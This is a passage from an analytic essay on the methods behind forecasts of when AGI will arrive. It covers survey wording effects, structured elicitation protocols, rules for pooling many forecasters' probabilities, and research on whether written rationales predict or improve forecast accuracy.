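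The gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through three points. Adamczewski found a respondent who gave 90% within 150 years and whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fitting method counts this as a minor error because it squares the gap of about ten percentage points, the same as if the curve had turned 50% into 60%. But the curve nearly eliminated the one-in-ten chance the respondent had given to a longer wait. Respondents never saw their curves, so they couldn't object.

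Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through every answer, and the group's overall forecast hardly changed. The poor fits therefore seem to have little effect on the survey's headline date. They matter more for estimating what one expert believes or how likely a very late date is.

### Every task or every job

A second difference in wording has an even larger effect. Some respondents are asked about *full automation of labor*, which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In principle this can't come later than high-level machine intelligence, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation that way. Yet in every survey, the 50% date for full automation is later than the one for high-level machine intelligence.

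| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row shows results from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. Its figures appear in a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got a 10% response rate. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from. The answers date from December 2024, about 21 months before publication, so they are weak evidence of what researchers think now.

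In a preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they don't know what causes the gap, but list several possibilities. Respondents are told to assume that science continues without major disruption only in the question about tasks. This difference can't explain much of the gap by itself. On the 2023 curve, the chance of automating every task is 50% by 2047, while the chance for every occupation doesn't reach 20% until 2051. For the possibility of disruption to lower the 2047 figure from 50% to below 20%, respondents would have to consider a disruption more than 60% likely, even if it would rule out automation entirely by then.

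Respondents may also have misread the question about occupations as being about adoption, although its wording excludes that reading. The mistake is easy to make; Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Or respondents may have assumed that occupations include physical work but tasks do not.

The order of the questions could matter too. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. The most common category they named was computer and mathematical work, the field most of them work in. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone who has thought about "every task" in the abstract.

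The 2023 survey had a third, indirect way of estimating the date. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area covered a fifth of the distance in five years, the rest would take another 20 at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years forecast for every task than to the 93 forecast for every occupation. But each respondent's projection covers only one area of AI, and the slowest area would presumably take longer.

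People who cite these surveys usually give the earlier date. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) acknowledges that its headline figure "biasedly" left out the answers about occupations. Adamczewski treats the two questions as measuring the same thing and combines them, with a different rule for pooling respondents, into a 50% date of 2073. This is fairer to the respondents who answered about occupations. But the combined date is for an event that neither group was asked about, and averaging won't correct the mistake if half of the respondents misread their question.

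### Shares that look like chances

Some surveys report the share of respondents who chose each answer, which isn't a probability of AGI. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers to choose a period rather than give a distribution. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. So 66% thought AGI already existed or would within five years, but this doesn't mean that the researchers gave it a 66% chance. If those who thought it existed were certain, the 44% who expected it within five years were each 55% sure, and everyone else gave it 10%, the average probability would be about 50%.

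The Forecasting Research Institute corrected a similar mistake. It had reported that the average expert on its panel gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for AI by 2030. But it had asked the experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that this scenario was the closest match. An expert who was sure that about a quarter of the panel would choose it could answer 23%, even if she saw almost no chance that a majority would. After readers including titotal objected, the institute's *Introducing LEAP* adopted the question's wording.

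### Made up on the spot, or measured badly?

One possible explanation for the differences between formats is that most respondents have no distribution over dates until a survey asks for one, and they put together an answer from whatever the question brings to mind. A request for a year might make a researcher think about how fast AI is moving, while a question about the next 20 years might make her think about what could go wrong. If so, there is no true 50% date behind the 17 and the 34, and averaging them doesn't recover one.

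Alternatively, respondents do have beliefs and the formats distort them. The distortion would have to be systematic, because random errors would mostly cancel out over hundreds of people. For example, respondents might avoid high probabilities when they have to type them in. If so, researchers could in principle measure the bias and correct for it.

One way to test whether people have settled beliefs about timelines is to give each person both formats and show them where their answers conflict. People with settled beliefs should be able to say which answer was wrong, and their final curves should be similar whichever format they saw first. If they are making up their answers, the first format should keep its influence. The AI Impacts surveys don't allow this test because each participant gets only one format, to avoid confusion.

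The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey comes somewhat closer. It asked the same groups both how long METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours in April, would be at the end of 2026 and when it would reach eight hours.

| Group | Median horizon at the end of 2026 | Eight hours, if growth continued at that pace | Median year given for eight hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | Autumn 2027 | 2028 |
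| Experts | 3.4 hours | Autumn 2027 | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | End of 2027 | 2037 |

The third column is a simple extrapolation from the Forecasting Research Institute's published medians. Forecasters may expect growth to slow, and the two medians in each row may come from different people. Still, the public's answers imply that the horizon doubles in about eight months and then takes about seven years to double again. Few people can have had that in mind, and they seem instead to have answered each question separately. The superforecasters, who have the most practice, came closest to consistency. The question about a year produced the later dates here, unlike in the researcher surveys, so a simple correction for one format won't work everywhere.

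Another test would be to repeat a question after a few weeks, when little has changed. People with settled beliefs should give nearly the same answers. Zhang and colleagues recontacted 49 people from the 2016 survey, and the group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, which was not a statistically significant change in such a small sample. But three years had passed, so a change could reflect new evidence. A stable group date could also hide large individual changes in opposite directions.

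Existing data may already allow a test of why the formats give different answers. In 2016, 39% of the respondents who were asked said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, and 33% said "a little" or "very little". The difference between formats should be much smaller in the first group if it comes from people without settled views, but about as large in both groups if the formats themselves distort beliefs.

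Both explanations are probably true of some respondents. Answers also varied with the format for near-term milestones such as automating the work of a retail salesperson, about which researchers presumably have firmer views, and psychologists had found similar effects in other kinds of forecasting. These findings suggest that the format itself causes some distortion. But it is hard to believe that people with settled views about automation would place the automation of every occupation 69 years after the automation of every task.

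### What structured elicitation does differently

Elicitation is the process of turning a person's beliefs into stated probabilities. A survey is a quick method of elicitation. Engineers, ecologists and health researchers often use slower methods, which aim to help experts work out their beliefs as well as report them.

The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF. A facilitator trains a small group of experts to state probabilities and reviews a written summary of the evidence with them. Each expert then privately writes down the lowest and highest values she finds plausible. She gives her median and quartiles only afterward, so that an early best guess doesn't pull her other answers toward it. The facilitator fits a curve to her answers and shows it to her. The experts then compare their curves, explain their reasons, and agree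 on a distribution that an impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion.

For AI timelines, the most valuable step may be showing people the curve fitted to their answers. The respondent who gave 0%, 2% and 10% would see that her curve reaches 50% only after 150 years, and could say whether she meant that. The facilitator would also have to ask separately for the chance that the event never happens, because someone who thinks it may never happen can't give a latest plausible date.

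The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", works remotely and doesn't require experts to agree. Experts study the question and give a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess, in that order, along with their reasons. For quantities, they also say how confident they are that the true value lies in their range. They then see one another's anonymous answers, discuss them, and give a second private estimate.

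The mathematician Roger Cooke added a test of the experts. Besides answering the real question, they give the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for perhaps ten quantities that the facilitator knows and they don't. For a well-calibrated expert, about nine of the ten true values should fall between the outer percentiles. If only four do, her intervals are too narrow, and her 80% interval for AGI probably is too. Cooke also uses the results to weight the experts' answers when combining them.

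Some of these steps have improved accuracy in trials. In the geopolitical tournament that Friedman and colleagues used, Welton Chang and colleagues found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested IDEA's method of asking for ranges with epidemiologists and ecologists. After adjustment to a stated confidence of 80%, the experts' ranges contained the truth 68% of the time, so the experts were still overconfident, but less so than in earlier studies. The result supports asking experts to state their own confidence more than asking for the extremes first.

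Victoria Hemming and colleagues had 76 people use the IDEA protocol to forecast 14 measurable events on the Great Barrier Reef. Feedback and discussion improved the second round of answers, partly by clarifying what the questions meant. In AI forecasting, discussion might similarly reveal that some respondents interpret "full automation of labor" as requiring adoption. None of the three studies isolates the effect of writing down reasons before giving numbers, and all used short-range questions, so their findings may not apply to forecasts of distant dates.

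The large surveys of AI researchers use few of the methods for improving expert judgment. The 2016 survey took about 12 minutes and covered many other subjects, which left no time for training or discussion. The 2023 survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks, which could eventually serve as something like Cooke's test questions, though the answers may take years to arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute uses more of these methods. It collects written reasons from its panel, and in the survey behind *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) it checked answers for coherence and gave participants a way to update them.

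*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that a slower procedure, the Delphi study, can work with a fairly large group. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds. This one had three rounds and 272 participants, who rated risks but did not forecast when AGI would arrive.

A full SHELF workshop with 2,000 researchers would be impractical. An online survey could still offer "never" as an answer, show each respondent her fitted curve and let her change it. It could also give a few hundred people both formats and ask them to resolve any conflict between their answers, which would help show whether they had a settled belief.

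## How should several people's forecasts be combined?

A survey of AI timelines can produce hundreds of probability curves, one per respondent, but most readers want a single curve. Pooling means combining several people's probabilities by a formula. The common formulas often give similar answers for a single yes-or-no question, but when the question is about dates, AGI can be likely to arrive in a given decade under one formula and unlikely under another.

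### Three rules

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 5%, 30% and 80%. The average is 38%, and the median, or middle answer, is 30%.

A third rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are p/(1 − p) for a probability p. The three forecasts correspond to odds of 0.053, 0.43 and 4. The cube root of their product is 0.45, which converts back to a probability of 0.45/1.45, or 31%.

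The rules differ more when one forecast is extreme:

| Forecasts | Average | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5%, 30%, 80% | 38% | 30% | 31% |
| 0.1%, 30%, 80% | 37% | 30% | 11% |

With the geometric mean, one person's forecast of 0.1% can lower the group's combined forecast to 11%. This sensitivity is an advantage if she has found a decisive obstacle to AGI, but a serious fault if she is overconfident.

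Averaging probabilities is exactly right when someone is sure that one of two forecasts is correct and thinks each is equally likely to be the correct one. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of hearing 10% from one expert and 1% from another. Her probability should then be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1%, or 5.5%, whereas the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. The same reasoning applies to a modeler with two incompatible models of AI progress. But usually each forecaster knows something the others don't, and the task is to combine that knowledge rather than guess who is right.

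### Averaging dates or averaging probabilities

Two confident forecasters give median dates of 2030 and 2060. Each forecast is a bell-shaped distribution with an 80% interval that runs three years either side of its median.

Averaging the forecasters' dates gives a median of 2045 and an 80% interval from 2042 to 2048. Yet each forecaster puts the probability of a date between 2040 and 2050 at about 1 in 100,000. Averaging their probabilities for each year gives a distribution with one peak around 2030, another around 2060, and almost no probability in between.

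The median of the two-peaked distribution is also 2045, so the median alone doesn't show that the group is split. It is very sensitive to how the forecasters are weighted, because the cumulative curve stays close to 50% for two decades. Giving the first forecaster 55% of the weight moves the median to about 2033, and giving the second 55% moves it to about 2057.

To apply the geometric rule to dates, one takes the geometric mean of the two probabilities for each year and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For these two forecasters, that produces a single bell curve centered on 2045, a year both consider very unlikely, with about 97% of its probability between 2040 and 2050. The rule multiplies probabilities, and the second forecaster's probability for 2030 is so tiny that the product for 2030 is smaller than the product for 2045. Most real forecasters leave more room for surprises than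 a bell curve does, which weakens or removes this effect.

There is a case for averaging dates if the penalty for an error is its square. *Opinion Pooling*, by Elkin and Pettigrew, gives the example of three people at a fair who estimate the weight of a marrow. The squared error of their average estimate is lower than the average of their individual squared errors, unless all the estimates agree. The same is true of dates. Suppose one forecaster says 2030 and another says 2060. If AGI arrives in 2030, their squared errors are 0 and 900, which average 450, while the squared error of 2045 is 225. Someone who must name a single year and fears a large miss could therefore reasonably name 2045, but shouldn't present it as a year in which either forecaster expects AGI.

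Averaging medians also fails if one forecaster thinks AGI will probably never arrive, because she has no median arrival year. Averaging the probabilities that AGI arrives by a given year still works, because she has a probability for every year, even though it never reaches 50%.

### Why no rule has every attractive property

Suppose the three forecasters at 5%, 30% and 80% learn of a laboratory result that they all agree is four times as likely if AGI is coming by 2035 as if it is not. Each multiplies her odds by four, which raises the forecasts to 17%, 63% and 94%. The group could pool these new forecasts, or pool the old ones and multiply the pooled odds by four.

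| Rule | Pool first, then learn | Learn first, then pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 71% | 58% |
| Median | 63% | 63% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 64% | 64% |

If we average forecasters' probabilities, the result depends on whether they update on new evidence before or after we combine their forecasts. The geometric rule gives the same result in either order, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity.

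The median does well here but has trouble with several outcomes at once. Suppose three people give these chances:

| | By 2035 | 2036 to 2050 | Later or never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Second | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Third | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 10% |

The medians add up to only 50%. Taking medians of the cumulative chances instead produces a coherent curve, with 20% by 2035 and 90% by 2050. But that curve implies a 70% chance of arrival between 2035 and 2050, which two of the three people think is unlikely.

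It would be nice to have a rule that meets all of these demands:

- If everyone gives a claim the same probability, the pool does too.
- The pooled probability of a claim depends only on people's probabilities for that claim.
- No single person's forecasts always become the group's.
- The order of learning and pooling makes no difference.

Elkin and Pettigrew explain why no method of combining forecasts can meet all four demands, at least when there are more than two possible outcomes, as there are with dates. The first two demands allow only weighted averages with fixed weights. A weighted average meets the fourth demand only if one person has all the weight, which the third demand rules out.

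The geometric rule fails the first two demands. Suppose two forecasters both give 50% to "after 2050 or never". One gives 1/6 to AGI by 2035 and 1/3 to 2036–2050, and the other swaps those two probabilities. Applying the geometric rule to all three periods produces a pooled probability of just over 51% for "after 2050 or never", although both forecasters said 50%. The bell curve around 2045 is an extreme case of the same fault.

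So a group has to drop one of the demands, and there is a good argument for dropping the fourth. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert on horses, but only Daniel thought that a horse called Sugar had probably won yesterday's race. Once they learn that Sugar did win, Daniel's opinion deserves more weight than before.

This idea also corrects the average in the laboratory example. Suppose the result had an 80% chance if AGI is coming by 2035 and a 20% chance if not. Before seeing it, the three forecasters would have given it probabilities of 23%, 38% and 68%. If the group resets their weights in proportion to these probabilities, to 18%, 29% and 53%, the weighted average of the updated forecasts is 71%, the same as when the group pooled the forecasts before updating.

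Another theorem supports averaging. If a pooled distribution is not a weighted average of the members' distributions, there is another distribution that every member expects to be more accurate. Both confident forecasters would therefore prefer some alternative to the bell curve around 2045. A forecast that everyone in a group would reject does not seem to represent the group.

Groups can also publish the range from 5% to 80% instead of one number. In Elkin and Pettigrew's comparison, rules that return ranges meet more of the demands than rules that return a single probability. But these rules give a bad forecaster as much influence as a good one, so one bad forecaster who says 99% can make the range too wide to be useful.

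### Extremising

If a doctor is 97% sure of the right dose of a drug and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% sure of the same dose, averaging would lower her confidence to 96.5%. The philosopher David Christensen argued that she should instead become more confident, since a second competent person has confirmed her judgment.

The size of the increase depends on how much of their evidence the two people share. Suppose three forecasters start from even odds, and each finds a different piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by 7/3. Each forecasts 70%, so all three rules give 70%. But anyone who had all three pieces would multiply the odds by 7/3 three times and get 93%. If the three had instead read the same article, there would be only one piece of evidence, and 70% would be right.

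Extremising adjusts a pooled forecast to account for forecasters having separate evidence. It raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%. In the example, a power of 3 turns 70% into 93%, which is exactly right if the forecasters' evidence is separate but much too high if they share it.

This assumes that people started from even odds. Suppose the three had instead started from a base rate of 10%, and each had found separate evidence that raised her forecast to 30%. Combining the evidence gives 86%. But extremising 30% with a power of 3 gives 7%, which is a move in the wrong direction, because extremising lowers any probability below 50%. Most people's probabilities for AGI by 2035 are below 50%, and the base rates they might have started from are lower still, so extremising could easily make their forecasts worse even if their evidence were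 entirely separate.

### What tournaments show

In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules on 69 geopolitical questions, using answers from about 1,300 forecasters. The geometric mean of odds beat the average and the median, and an extremised version, which raises the pooled odds to a power above 1, had the best Brier score. But they found the best power after the outcomes were known, and it could have been anywhere from about 1.2 to 3.9. Powers in that range would turn a pooled 70% into 73% to 97%.

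Data from Metaculus point the same way on the geometric mean, but less clearly on extremising. These are Brier scores, where lower is better, on about 850 yes-or-no questions that have resolved:

| Rule | Equal weights | More weight for recent forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| The same, extremised with a power of 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.115 |

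Giving stale forecasts less weight helped about twice as much as choosing the best formula. Extremising, which pushes the combined probability towards 0 or 1, made almost no difference to the Brier score and did worse on a score that penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Extremising with a smaller power, 1.5, did help on recent questions. However, the Metaculus crowd was clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a power that suited its older forecasts may not work for newer ones.

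Metaculus uses a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. In one formula it has used, the nth oldest forecast gets a weight proportional to e^√n, so with 100 forecasters, the latest 25 get about 78% of the weight. On date questions, each forecaster draws a whole distribution and may leave some probability for dates beyond the end of the range. The site shows the community's quartiles as well as its median, but people who quote its AGI forecast usually repeat only the median.

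Weighting people by their record apparently improves only a little on a large crowd's recent median, even with thousands of past answers to learn from. For years the site also published a "Metaculus Prediction", which, as Metaculus describes it, gave more weight to forecasters with better records and extremised the result. On questions that resolved in 2021, it scored slightly better than the ordinary community forecast, at 0.107 against 0.108. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives 0.122 against 0.127 across all questions, with possibly larger differences for subjects such as AI. Metaculus dropped this version in November 2024.

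Forecasters' track records may matter more in smaller groups, and when the forecast is of a date. Every week during the 2023–24 flu season, researchers asked people when hospital admissions would peak in ten American states, a question that is settled within months. The pooled forecast became more certain, though not necessarily more accurate, around the time of the peak when the researchers weighted forecasters by past performance, but not when they weighted everyone equally.

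### Pooling forecasts of AGI

These findings come from questions that were resolved quickly and had many forecasters, who may have known different things. Forecasts of AGI timelines differ in several ways that matter when combining them.

Much of the evidence is shared. Suppose each forecaster's median date is typically wrong by ten years, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The typical error of the average of n dates is then

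10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) years.

If the correlation between forecasters' errors, ρ, is 0.5, the typical error is 8.7 years for two forecasters, 7.4 for ten and 7.1 for a thousand, so the last 990 people barely reduce it. Two forecasters whose errors were unrelated would do about as well as the thousand. Nobody knows the correlation for AGI forecasts, but it is unlikely to be small because so many forecasters rely on METR's time horizons. Metaculus users can also see the community forecast, except for a period after a question opens, so later answers partly repeat earlier ones.

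Sarma and colleagues argue that the move toward earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models all show it. This is right to the extent that these methods use different evidence, but the forecasters all watched the same chatbots improve, and many of them probably read one another's forecasts.

Pooling also can't remove a bias that the whole group shares, as Metaculus acknowledges. People who volunteer to forecast AGI, or who choose to work on it, may take early arrival more seriously than equally informed people who do neither. A survey with a low response rate has a similar problem. Adding volunteers of the same kind would make the pooled date more stable without reducing its bias.

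Kokotajlo's 2030, Ord's 2038 and the expert panel's conditional 2050 are forecasts for different events, so their average, 2039, isn't a forecast for any of them. Anyone combining them should first convert them to one definition or leave some out.

Nobody has a record of forecasting AGI's arrival, so someone combining forecasts would have to weight people by their scores on other AI questions or on Cooke's test questions. Those scores are probably better than nothing, but the weights would depend on the combiner's judgment of how well skill on such questions carries over to forecasting AGI.

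### Whose reasons support the pooled number?

The three forecasters have reasons for 5%, 30% and 80% respectively, but none of them believes 38% or has an argument for it. Elkin and Pettigrew call such a number a compromise, which members can accept for the group's purposes without believing it.

Philosophers disagree about whether a group is justified in believing a conclusion that its members reach for different reasons. Alvin Goldman imagined 100 museum guards. Twenty have good reason to believe that Albert is planning a theft, another twenty that Bernard is, and another twenty that Cecil is. So 60 of the 100 justifiably believe that some guard is planning a theft, and Goldman thinks this majority justifies the group in believing it. Jennifer Lackey objected that, by the same test, the group should also believe that Albert isn't planning a theft, that Bernard isn't, and that Cecil isn't.

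AGI forecasters can be in the same position. Some may expect AGI by 2035 from scaling, others from new algorithms, and others from imitating the brain, while each camp thinks the other two routes will fail. Most forecasters may then support a pooled forecast of 60%, although most also expect any given route to fail. If the camps compared evidence, they might conclude that there are three promising routes and go above 60%, or that each camp has found the flaw in the others' plans and go far below it. Lackey herself holds that a group belief is justified only if it would survive such disclosure. By her standard, many pooled AGI forecasts have not been shown to be justified, because the forecasters have never put their evidence together. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* says that forecasters are encouraged to share their reasoning in comments, which helps, but the formula pools only the numbers.

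Defenders of aggregates can reply that a good record can stand in for reasons, as it does for a weather forecaster. If a pooling method has given good probabilities in the past, its next output is evidence, whether or not any forecaster can explain it. This argument is convincing for questions about next year's elections. It is weaker for AGI because the method's record comes from a different kind of question, so a skeptic can accept that record and still give the pooled date little weight.

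Pooling has some value even when the forecasters have no track record. The result about squared errors also applies to probabilities, for any event. If AGI arrives by 2035, the three forecasters' Brier scores will average 0.48, and the pooled 38% will score 0.38 (lower is better). If it doesn't arrive, they will average 0.24, and the pool will score 0.15. So a reader with no reason to trust one of the three more than the others should choose the average over a forecaster picked at random.

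But this guarantee only compares the pool with its own members. If AGI arrives, someone outside the pool who said 50% out of ignorance will score 0.25 and beat the pool. The guarantee also doesn't justify keeping a forecast that the reader knows is faulty. If she finds a mistake that undermines the argument behind the 5%, she should leave that forecast out and average the other two, which gives 55%.

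## Do stated reasons improve forecasts or settle disagreements?

A reader who rejects a forecast after finding a mistake in its argument assumes that bad arguments tend to come with inaccurate forecasts. Researchers can test this in forecasting tournaments, where thousands of people have written down their reasons before anyone knew the outcome. Bad arguments do tend to come with less accurate forecasts, but the quality of an argument only weakly predicts the accuracy of any single forecast. It is harder to show that giving reasons improves a forecast. When people with opposing views about AI spent weeks exchanging reasons, they hardly changed their views.

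### What accurate forecasters write

Forecasters in a 2019 tournament predicted whether North Korea would launch a ballistic missile of medium or longer range that summer. One wrote about how far Kim Jong Un goes to get attention when he feels ignored. Another wrote that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017, which is a first step towards a base rate. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, trained a program to recognise comparisons with past cases from words such as "average", "last" and "highest". They then checked whether forecasters who made such comparisons were more accurate.

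Forecasters who made such comparisons tended to be modestly more accurate. In the 2019 data, which covered 485 people and 27,507 written rationales, the correlation between making these comparisons and being accurate was 0.18, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In the larger tournament that Friedman and colleagues also studied, it was 0.32. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two things have in common, which is about 10% in the larger tournament.

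Karvetski and colleagues also distinguished rationales that weigh competing considerations, with many "howevers", from those that pile up reasons on one side, with many "moreovers". In 2019, weighing competing considerations had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy, while piling up reasons on one side had a correlation of 0.11, about the same as the length of the rationale. In an earlier study, *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) found that the top 500 forecasters on a public site wrote justifications that were longer, less emotional and harder to read than those of the bottom 500.

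Researchers can now use language models to look for subtler habits in rationales. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used GPT-4o to score 55,463 rationales from the older tournament on sixty habits, such as oversimplifying or relying on gut feeling. They combined the sixty scores into one grade, choosing the weights that best predicted accuracy and testing them on other rationales. The grade's correlation with accuracy was 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for a forecaster's average over a season. The second figure is higher because averaging over many questions removes much of the luck.

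People had rated some of the same rationales for usefulness, and the researchers later repeated the comparison on a separate study with new questions.

| Rationales | Model's grade, single forecast | Human rating, single forecast | Model's grade, forecaster | Human rating, forecaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older tournament, rated by people | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Separate study, 2025 questions | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

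GPT-4o's training data might have included the outcomes of the older questions. The 2025 questions, in the second row, closed long after that data ended, and the model's grades were still informative.

In the older tournament, human raters gave longer rationales higher marks, although length had almost no relationship with the accuracy of a single forecast. They hardly penalised extreme confidence, one of the clearest warning signs of inaccuracy. The comparison with the model wasn't quite fair to the raters, because they saw only the rationale. The model also had the probability, so it could detect whether the two matched, which was among the strongest signs of accuracy.

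Someone reading an argument about AGI usually has one rationale on one question, so the figures for single forecasts fit her case better. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy. The grades were also much more useful for identifying bad forecasts than excellent ones. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by grade, accuracy rose clearly from the lowest-graded group to the third and only slightly after that. If the same is true of AGI forecasts, it is fair to discount a date because the argument for it is careless, but there is little reason to prefer a date with a brilliant argument to one with a merely competent argument.

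Where a forecaster has a track record, it predicts her accuracy better than the grade of her rationales does. Accuracy in one season had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy in the next, compared with 0.55 for rationale grades. But rationales can be graded without a track record, and nobody has one for forecasting the arrival of AGI.

### Does giving reasons make forecasts better?

These correlations don't show that better reasons produce better forecasts, because a conscientious person may both look harder for information and write more carefully. If a tournament required a careless forecaster to mention a base rate, he might look one up, write it down and keep his original forecast.

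Experiments come closer to an answer. In the older tournament, the organisers randomly assigned forecasters to a short training course that taught them to use base rates and avoid overconfidence, among other things. The course improved Brier scores, and those who took it also made more comparisons with past cases. The comparisons may have helped, but the course could also have worked by making people less confident, with the extra comparisons as a side effect.

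In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested a more direct way of encouraging good reasons. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to four groups for ten months. The organisers judged one group on how well their explanations followed the guidelines from the course (process accountability), a second only on accuracy (outcome accountability), a third on both, and a control group on neither.

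Asking forecasters for good reasons may help their readers more than it helps the forecasters themselves. In a ten-month experiment, forecasters who were held accountable for either their outcomes or their process did better than a control group. Those judged on outcomes did better than those judged on process, and their lead grew over time. But the explanations written by forecasters judged on process were more useful to other forecasters and improved the accuracy of those who read them.

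Giving reasons has only a small effect on the writer's own accuracy. In the 2022 analysis by Karvetski and colleagues, process accountability was associated with about 21 extra words per rationale and an accuracy improvement of 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for training and 0.18 for working in a team. In the experiments in the 2017 doctoral dissertation *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability*, accountability generally didn't help with highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made judgments worse. The arrival of AGI is becoming a political subject, though it isn't obviously random in this sense.

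### How reasons can mislead

Even an honest forecaster may not know why she chose a particular probability. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favored the one on the far right. They explained their choices by describing the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. When the experimenters suggested that position had made a difference, almost everyone denied it.

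The same problem appears in milder form in the tournament data. In the final season, forecasters ticked a box if they had compared the question with past cases. Their answers correlated only 0.29 with the comparisons that Karvetski and colleagues' program found in their text, and the program's scores predicted accuracy better. Some of the mismatch must come from errors by the program, since it often disagreed with human readers too. But forecasters' reports of their methods are evidently unreliable even as descriptions of what they wrote.

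Explaining why something might happen can also make it seem more likely. In experiments from the 1970s, people read about a psychiatric patient and then explained why he might later have run for political office, for example. They then rated that event as more likely, even though they knew the experimenters had made it up. The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed many such findings in 1991 and argued that when people explain an event, they temporarily treat it as true, and that this affects what evidence they notice and how they interpret it. A forecaster who spends a week writing about how AGI could arrive by 2030, or why it can't, runs this risk.

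The usual remedy is to have people argue against their own view. In a 1980 study, Asher Koriat and colleagues found that writing down reasons against a chosen answer made people's confidence more realistic, but writing down reasons for it did not. This agrees with the finding about "howevers". The worry also has limits, because causal explanations, which appeared in 77% of the rationales that GPT-4o graded, were not associated with lower accuracy.

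Detail has a similar effect. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The average answer was 0.14%. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations that year. The average answer was 0.47%, although the second event is only one of the ways the first could happen. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the story easier to believe.

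Scenarios like *AI 2027* are full of such detail. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole story has only a 35% chance of coming true, but each added step may make it more convincing. *AI 2027* acknowledges that events will not follow its script. It defends the exercise on the grounds that working out a complete picture reveals connections that a list of probabilities doesn't, and that concrete predictions let other people disagree in public and check later who was right.

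That is a good defense of scenarios as a way to think and to invite criticism, but it doesn't make the scenario a reason for a high probability of AGI by 2027. The low probability of the whole story doesn't count against that date either, because AGI could arrive by 2027 in many other ways. Critics of short timelines can make the opposite mistake by listing ten things that must all go right and multiplying their probabilities. If they overlook some ways around an obstacle, their estimate will be too low. To use a scenario as evidence about dates, a reader has to find claims in it that also apply to many other scenarios, such as a claim about how much AI will speed up research.

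### The persuasion tournament

If stated reasons carry information, the forecasts of people who exchange them should converge. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about catastrophes and related developments over the coming decades. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions with people from their own group, then worked in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The institute paid for persuasive explanations as well as for accurate forecasts.

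Few people changed their minds during months of discussion, and the experts' median probability of human extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters' afterwards. They disagreed much less about dates. The median superforecaster gave about a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed, and the median expert gave about 46%. Extinction from AI depends on when powerful AI arrives, but also on whether it would turn against people and whether they could stop it, so an argument that settled the date would leave most of the dispute about extinction unresolved.

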